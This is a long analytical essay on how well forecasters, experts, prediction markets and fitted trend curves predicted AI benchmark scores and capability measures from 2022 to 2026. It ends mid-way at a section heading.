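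The total was close to what he had expected, partly because his mistakes cancelled out. He had expected the biggest gain to come from choosing better among many answers. OpenAI did find a method that added about 10 points, but Steinhardt disqualified the result because the training used data the contest did not allow. Within weeks of the deadline, another team reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code, which the rules also excluded. So forecasters of benchmark scores have to predict which methods the rules will allow as well as what models will be able to do.

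### How forecasts changed after Minerva

Minerva quickly raised forecasts of MATH scores. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. By July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 64.1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute was also collecting forecasts on MATH when Minerva's result came out. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked superforecasters and domain experts for forecasts, had them try to persuade one another, and then asked again. In the first round, which ended around July, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. Minerva came within five points of that two years early. The superforecasters gave much higher forecasts in the final round, and one participant cited the misses in Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

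The experts had given higher forecasts from the start. Steinhardt thinks some of them may have heard about Minerva before the first round closed. In that case, their expertise would have helped them hear the news sooner, which is different from foreseeing a break.

Forecasters did not revise all their related predictions after Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark. On Metaculus, the expected date for AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad barely moved. This may have been reasonable at the time, because Olympiad problems mostly require proofs, while MATH problems have short final answers. Still, a jump on one mathematics test was some evidence that progress on others could be faster than people had thought.

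In 2023 Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first among the forecasters he could compare, with himself slightly behind, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters. This reversed his impression from the year before that experts were the most pessimistic group. He suggests that the earlier expert views came from casual conversations, while the tournament experts had time and a small incentive to be accurate. Experts who agree to register forecasts may also be better informed than those who don't.

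The ranking rests on only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was both a contestant and the judge. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he could not score its forecasters directly. He checked their forecasts against the Metaculus forecast of August 2023, which gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the figures were 50% and 30%. This is a sensible stopgap, but it compares the forecasts with another forecast rather than with the eventual scores.

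Later results support the ranking of the experts and superforecasters, but they make all the forecasts look less accurate. The best MATH score before 2025 was 94.8%, according to the resolved Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The experts' median for 2024 had been 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%, and Steinhardt's median had been 80.7%. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd expected only 88% by June 2025. These forecasters had adjusted to Minerva enough to predict well a year ahead, but they overestimated how much progress would slow after that.

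One participant in both contests later wrote, in a comment on Steinhardt's review, that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The score was a broken-leg cue, a decisive fact outside the published series. The few people who knew it had obligations to OpenAI that kept it out of the forecasts, so the contests measured only what people could infer from public information.

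### The tournament's AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Several concerned AI, including four on benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, Olympiad gold and QuALITY, which tests how well a model answers questions about long texts. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
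|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four questions depended largely on the progress of language models, so the combined evidence is much closer in strength to that of a single question than to that of four independent ones. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Both groups underestimated progress, and even the experts gave what happened only about a one in four chance on average.

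The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both cases the experts expected more progress and were further from the truth. The climate and AI experts were different people, but both groups may tend to expect faster progress in the technology they know, which would make them look skilled only when a trend breaks upwards.

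Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On average, individual forecasters with either kind of expertise did no better than a no-change forecast or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

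These results favour extrapolation across the whole set of questions, but many of those questions were easy for simple rules because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The institute's summary does not compare people with the simple rules on the AI questions alone, so the tournament's headline results do not show which did better when AI progress jumped.

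A rough comparison is possible for MATH. A forecaster who assumed just after Minerva that the top score would stay at 50.3% would have been about 44 points below the best score before 2025. A straight line from the first MATH scores through Minerva reaches 100% by early 2024, so a forecaster who extended it and capped it at 100% would have been five points too high. The experts' median was 15 points too low. Extrapolation was therefore closest, but mainly because scores cannot exceed 100%; the same line was 14 points too high in June 2023. Before Minerva, a forecaster could have extrapolated only from the flat scores of 2021.

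The tournament was also meant to test whether forecasters could learn from each other's arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change either side's views on existential risk. The superforecasters' MATH forecasts, however, rose sharply after a single published result. The questions were very different, because a new test score can immediately show that a forecast for 2024 is too low, and nothing comparable exists for a risk over the rest of the century. Still, both results fit the general pattern of these contests, in which forecasters mostly changed their minds after a jump happened.

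### The wager on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had already made a bet about jumps in AI progress. Christiano expected progress to be fairly smooth, at least in areas where many people were working. Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and sudden advances were more likely. In November 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled within a few years, and chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025.

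Christiano first put the probability at 4%. He then looked through ten past Olympiads and found that winning gold was easier than he had remembered, because solving four of the six problems was sometimes enough. He judged that a very good theorem prover would have had a realistic chance in two of the ten years and a difficult but possible task in four others, and he raised his estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky started from a Metaculus forecast of about 8%, thought it much too low, and put his own probability at at least 16%. The Metaculus question also required the developers to release their AI publicly before the competition, a condition Yudkowsky set aside.

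*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the final terms. The stakes were credibility, measured in bits, where one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. The stakes are unequal because both men thought gold was unlikely, so its absence would be little evidence of which of them was right.

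AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. Yudkowsky was closer, having given this at least a 16% chance, while Christiano had given it 8%. If Yudkowsky's forecast is taken as 16%, his Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Christiano's forecast was close to the 8.6% from the tournament's experts and well above the superforecasters' 2.3%.

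A few others were closer still. One commenter on the bet gave 30%, but explained it only as an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. A play-money market on Manifold opened at high odds in early 2022, and one trader reported betting it down from 58% to 40%. These early odds are weak evidence because the market was new, commenters noticed that it behaved strangely at first, and traders had little reason to tie up their play money for more than three years. By July 2024, after an AI had reached silver-medal standard, the market stood at 69%. Traders therefore thought gold was likely a year ahead, though few forecasters had expected it in 2022.

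Christiano thought the bet would reveal little about trend extrapolation, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It was also a poor test of his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems with AI. He described the bet mostly as a test of his intuition about an area he had never worked in. But he said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%.

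Even taken at face value, one bit is weak evidence. An observer who had trusted both men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and it would take seven independent wins of the same size to favour him by more than a hundred to one. One commenter argued that even two to one was too strong because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that a much smaller update would be reasonable. Christiano had wanted more bets, but the two could not find other clear disagreements that would be settled soon enough.

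## Did AI progress change pace in 2024, and how soon could anyone tell?

A jump on a single benchmark, like Minerva's on MATH, doesn't show whether AI progress as a whole has changed pace. To tell, forecasters need a measure that keeps working for years while individual benchmarks saturate. The two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both rose faster after 2024 than before, and the change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models. In September 2024, anyone following the news could have suspected a change, but the first thorough tests came more than a year later.

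### How the two measures work

An old model scores close to zero on a hard benchmark and a new model scores close to 100% on an easy one, so neither test can show how far apart the models are. The ECI compares them through models of intermediate ability. If one of these took both tests, its two scores indicate how much harder the hard test is, which puts the old and new models on the same scale. Ho and colleagues did this for all their models at once, using a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that made their S-curve best reproduce 1,324 benchmark scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the estimated abilities to rise steadily over time.

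Epoch AI's scores use arbitrary units, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 points, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150. The 20-point difference does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% better.

METR's time horizon comes from 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. For each model, METR fits the curve

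ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. A better model has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task gets twice as long. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, which is t = 2^(α/β).

*tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), reported METR's first estimates of GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The logit of success is 1.39 higher at 80% than at 50%, and 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings of 25 minutes, so β, the drop in the logit per doubling of task length, was about 0.57. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task.

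The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Their formula implies that the horizon doubles with each gain of about 4.5 ECI points. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double in about seven months, and at 15 points a year, in less than four.

### The break and the jumps

Those two rates are close to what happened. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that METR's time-horizon trend sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Both measures show faster progress starting in 2024, but they differ on how much faster.

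OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The table compares some record scores from Epoch AI's later data with a line that starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and rises 8 points a year, the old pace.

| Release | Model | ECI | Old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 132 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 | 134 |
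| April 2025 | o3 | 147 | 137 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 139 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 146 |

The gap reached 9 points within six months, then grew by only about 2 more over the next eight months. In August 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have thought that reasoning models had caused a one-time jump and that progress had then almost returned to its old pace. By June 2026 the gap was more than 16 points, which is much easier to explain if the slope of the trend also changed.

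Results on individual tests changed more sharply. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score went from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. On the logit scale this is a gain of 2.8 units, or about 17 months of progress at 2 units a year, which is a large jump but smaller than the twelvefold increase in the score suggests. METR's measure shows a similar jump. On its current tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model of May 2024, has a time horizon of 5 or 6 minutes, and o3 has one of about two hours.

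### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether allowing for a change of pace improves forecasts. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure y over time t:

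| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models |
| Bent line | a straight line, with one bend if the data justify it |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) |
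| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

They first fitted every curve to the early part of a series, which ended in January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI, and used it to predict the later results. They then added one more result, refitted the curves, made new predictions, and repeated this until they ran out of data. This imitates a forecaster who updates a trend as each new model comes out.

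The researchers had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit. They took the square root of the average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, since one miss of 6 points adds as much to the sum of squared errors as four misses of 3 points.

With so few models, a single one could easily change the ranking. The researchers therefore left out individual results or short stretches of data and checked whether the winner changed. They counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these checks. They also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record scores or only the main releases of three companies. Their broad conclusions stayed the same.

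Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models started above the old line and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. In Epoch AI's later data, reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year and other models gained 6. Some smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a single sharp break.

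A single straight line predicted WeirdML results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that developers have not trained models for. The test may also have missed an acceleration, because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

The reasoning split has an advantage over the other curves because it uses information that a list of dates and scores doesn't contain. Someone has to notice that some models are of a new kind and judge that this matters for forecasting. In September 2024, a curve-fitting program would have had one or two unusually high scores in its data. People who had read about o1 also knew that OpenAI had trained it in a new way, the kind of broken-leg cue that judgment can add to a statistical model, and this gave them a reason to start a second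 line.

But Epoch AI chose the split in 2026, after reasoning models' importance had become clear. The split's success does not show that a forecaster in 2024 would have picked out this change from the year's other announcements. The category is also blurry, because over the same few months developers did more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power to answer with, and had them write out their reasoning. Even a forecaster who identified the new kind of model immediately could not have estimated its rate of improvement from o1-preview and o1-mini, because both came out on the same day.

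### Who noticed, and when?

Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of the 2024 change. OpenAI's own researchers were probably the first to recognise it, since they could see o1's results before its release, but they had commercial reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders could identify a new kind of model in September 2024, but measuring a new pace took longer.

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to Ho and colleagues, the paper found that the doubling time may have shortened in 2024, from seven months to four. The paper came out only six months after o1-preview. However, METR's main estimate was still seven months, because it fitted one trend to all the data since 2019. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but the steady exponential fitted much better.

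Opinions were still divided that August. When GPT-5's time horizon was published, one reader in tdo's thread took the 80% figure of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the accelerating growth forecast in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had seen good arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would make progress much faster, and thought the horizon might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. He had a sensible reason to expect faster progress and was right that it would speed up, but that reason gave him little basis for estimating by how much.

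In the following months, researchers gave the change more weight in their trend fits. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted a bent line to their ability scores and found that the pace had risen 1.95-fold in April 2024. They also found that a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. In January 2026, METR published an 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024 alongside the long-run estimate. Epoch AI's comparison of curves followed in April, 19 months after o1-preview.

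Some of this delay was unavoidable. If the pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year with no jump, the new trend line is less than 2 points above the old one after three months and 3.5 points above it after six. The 90% range for o1-mini's score is about 5 points wide. A forecaster therefore needs scores from several models, or a good reason from outside the data, to tell a new slope from noise.

A more sensitive test can detect a change sooner, but it produces many false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of the pace and found that their method usually detected it within two or three months when the scores were moderately noisy. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The method's threshold was a twofold increase, so the 1.95-fold increase in the real data would not have triggered it.

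### The cost of using the wrong slope

In March 2025 the leading time horizon was about an hour. Extending it to December 2026, 21 months later, gives very different answers for the two doubling times that METR's data suggested:

- with a doubling every seven months, 2^(21/7) = 8 hours;
- with a doubling every four months, 2^(21/4) = about 38 hours.

The faster forecast is nearly five times the slower one. The ratio between them doubles about every nine months, so the choice of forecast makes little difference for the next model but a large difference two years ahead.

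In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast based on a four-month doubling time was almost exactly right, and the one based on seven months was too low by a factor of five.

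This comparison is less precise than it looks because the starting and final figures come from different tests. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the update. It had warned that the previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. METR added that model in May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes it as the last point on the old plot. A change of pace in the summer of 2026 would therefore have been hard to see on METR's measure until November.

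The long tasks were also a weak point. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. Some changes moved individual horizons by more than a factor of two, but none moved the doubling time by more than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

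*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it was to choose a slope even after the break was well known. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

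METR's November figure of about a working week is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. Her March guess was for tasks like those in METR's old set, so the new figure doesn't settle whether that guess was right. But it suggests that her first adjustment was too small and her second too large. She made the second partly in response to a single result with a very wide margin of error, though she also cited examples of AI completing software projects that would take people weeks or months.

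### Could the acceleration be a mistake?

Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI's pace to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, which is the most obvious difficulty with the idea that reasoning models caused it. However, the method can produce an early date by itself, because it fits a bent line, which can't jump. Suppose that progress runs at 6 points a year until September 2024, when reasoning models add 4 points at once and raise the pace to 14 points a year. If the new line is extended backwards, it meets the old one 4/(14 − 6) = half a year earlier, in March. A fit that has to join the two lines will tend to put the bend near that point. The assumed jump is realistic, because o1-mini scored about 4 points more than the best other model of September 2024.

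This explains the date but doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the whole acceleration. Models not classed as reasoning models sped up too. In Epoch AI's data, their best score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points by February 2025. Developers may have been using more reinforcement learning or better data before they released anything called a reasoning model. GPT-4 may also have been unusually far ahead in 2023, which would make the following year look slow. The 2023 scores are uncertain by several points, so noise may account for part of the difference. Separating reasoning models from other models is still useful for forecasting.

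A more serious objection is that both measures may be distorted in the same way. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If these tests also separate strong models more sharply than older tests do, the ECI may rise faster even when ability grows steadily. METR's tasks may have a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, and the leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025.

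The flat stretch in difficulty can't explain the growth that came afterwards. METR's estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. Both estimates are above the flat stretch, and together they imply a doubling about every 113 days, much faster than the long-run figure of 196 days. Two noisy estimates are not strong evidence, but they are consistent with METR's later results. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

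The ECI is harder to defend, because nobody can check it against a fixed set of benchmarks that never saturates. WeirdML, which is a single test, shows no acceleration. That result would be expected if new benchmarks had distorted the ECI, but also if developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions. The ECI's agreement with the time horizon is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the two measures were independent.

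The speed-up may also be real but narrow. Epoch AI notes that its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November update, its staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that the two models with the highest ECI scores still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

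Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are good reasons not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can take over. They are weaker evidence about the change of pace in 2024, because ability can be low and still be rising quickly. To show that the acceleration was confined to tasks with checkable answers, researchers would need a series on other kinds of work that starts before 2024.

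Finally, the faster pace may not last. Developers at first used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. If reinforcement learning began at 1% of the total, its share could grow at most a hundredfold, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total. Progress might then slow. No slowdown was visible by June 2026, when the ECI had gained about 12.5 points in the ten months since GPT-5, or 15 points a year.

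Some evidence points to a further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads METR's graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models as showing a trend of about 29 points a year. METR argued that a jump alone didn't explain the scores. But dprkay found that they also fit a jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Outsiders can do little to choose between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

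## Who forecast the benchmark scores of 2025 and 2026 best?

At the end of 2024, people forecasting the next year's test scores had to judge how much difference the first reasoning models had made from only a few months of results. The website AI Digest asked 421 people for forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so only some respondents knew about its jump in score on FrontierMath (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

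The respondents expected fast progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers. AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less.

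Besides FrontierMath, the survey asked about four benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs to fix, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

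| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, and two of the medians were almost exactly right. Some of the outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the outcome concern somewhat different tests.

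The accuracy of the median FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. People who forecast before o3 missed a jump that was only weeks away, and their median was about 30 points too low. People who forecast after o3 expected too much from the next twelve months, and their median was about 10 points too high. Pooling the two groups gave a median of 40%, although neither group's own median was close to that. An Epoch AI researcher was still expecting too much in May 2025, when he forecast a score well above 50%. He later concluded that he had given o3's sudden gain too much weight.

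### Wrong starting points

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the trend in scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

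A third cause was the starting score. The survey gave the record as 35%, but its organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Going from 35% to 62% is a gain of 1.1 on the logit scale. The same gain from 45% leads to 71%, so the outdated record could account for about 9 of the 20 points.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models were well suited to coding, that companies were working hard to raise this score, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%.

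Here too, people may have started from the wrong score. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 was the best of five attempts at each problem, while the survey counted only single attempts. The best valid score that December was 62%. Someone who started at 71.7% and forecast 88% expected a gain of 1.06 logits. The same gain from 62% leads to 83%, close to the actual 80.9%. This can't be the full explanation, because other respondents started from 55%, the only figure in the survey until the organisers updated it several weeks after launch.

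### Who did well in the survey?

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average was 81%, very close to the intended 80%, whereas the ranges that Hypermind forecasters gave in 2022 for MATH and MMLU were far too narrow. However, only about 130 to 150 people gave valid ranges for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the other respondents.

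Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later, though the difference was well within chance. This comparison doesn't support the idea that the group succeeded because all its members expected rapid progress in a year of rapid progress. The date by which someone expects human-level machines is evidently a poor guide to how well they will forecast a test score one year ahead.

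Cotra came third. She registered her forecasts a week before OpenAI announced o3 and reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had expected too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of the project's staff came 10th and 16th out of 413 ranked forecasters. They did especially well on Cybench, where most people were too cautious, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

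Forecasting after o3 was announced seems to have helped. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who forecast before the announcement. Of the 40 people ahead of him, 33 (83%) had forecast after it, compared with 67% of all ranked forecasters. Late entrants had information that nobody could have got from the earlier scores, although some early entrants, such as Cotra, did very well without it.

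### The crowd against fitted curves

A few weeks after the survey closed, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a formal extrapolation for almost the same date, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods of predicting the best score of any AI agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Two methods used an S-curve to predict benchmark scores directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability from one of those inputs, then converted it into a score.

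One of the general measures was a single weighted combination of many benchmark scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The other was an Elo rating, as used in chess, from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues backtested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to earlier results and checking its predictions against later ones.

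They then chose a method that had done well in the backtests and needed only public data, since many developers do not disclose computing power. It works in two steps:

rating = a + b × release date

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × rating)))

Substituting the first equation into the second makes the logit of the score equal to c + d × (a + b × release date), a straight line in time. The method is therefore a logit line for each benchmark, but it estimates the pace of progress from the ratings. This helps when a benchmark has only a few results, because the ratings of leading models covered a much longer period than their scores on the newest benchmarks.

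Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with the basic software the team had used in its own tests of 17 models, and 87% with the best supporting software developers could build. The higher forecast is the one to compare with the survey, which asked for the best score anyone would achieve. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench they forecast 0.73, using data only from agents that nobody had tried hard to improve.

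The straight and logit lines in the table run through the best scores known at two dates in 2024 and extend to the end of 2025. The dates are June and December for RE-Bench, April and December for OSWorld, and November and December for FrontierMath. RE-Bench has no logit line because its scores can exceed 1.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Straight line (own calculation) | Logit line (own calculation) | Outcome |
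|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | | | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | | | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.05 | | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 60% | | 43% | 54% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | | over 100% | almost 100% | 40.7% |

The crowd and the formula gave nearly the same forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench, and the formula was slightly closer on each. Since a careful extrapolation made nearly the same errors as the crowd, the results suggest that most of the crowd's error on these tests did not come from a failure to extrapolate.

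The crowd did much better on RE-Bench, but the comparison is unfair to the formula, which forecast the scores of agents built with little development effort. Pimpale and colleagues were also appropriately uncertain. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached that score about a year earlier than expected, which was still within the range, but a range of nearly eight years is of little use for planning.

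They warned that they had fitted the curves almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models, and some of them thought the forecasts were too conservative for that reason. The formula could not include this judgment about a break in the trend. Raising the forecasts would have reduced the error on Cybench and RE-Bench but increased it on SWE-bench Verified. They had correctly identified the new development but could not tell which benchmarks it would affect most.

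The simple lines' forecasts depend heavily on how the scores are dated. On OSWorld, the logit line gives 54% if the record of 24.5% counts as a December score. If it counts as an October score, the line is steeper and covers more time, so it gives 70%, which is close to the outcome. On RE-Bench, the same change raises the straight line's forecast from 1.05 to 1.38, which is further from the outcome. When a line is drawn through two scores a few months apart, the choice of dates matters as much as whether a person or a formula makes the forecast.

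FrontierMath is the clearest case of judgment beating extrapolation. Any line through the scores of 2% in November and 24% in December reaches the maximum within months. The crowd recognised that o3's gain was mostly a one-time jump, as Steinhardt had with Minerva's. Even among respondents who forecast after o3, the median of about 50% was far closer to the actual score than either line. A no-change forecast of 24% would have been 17 points too low.

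### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

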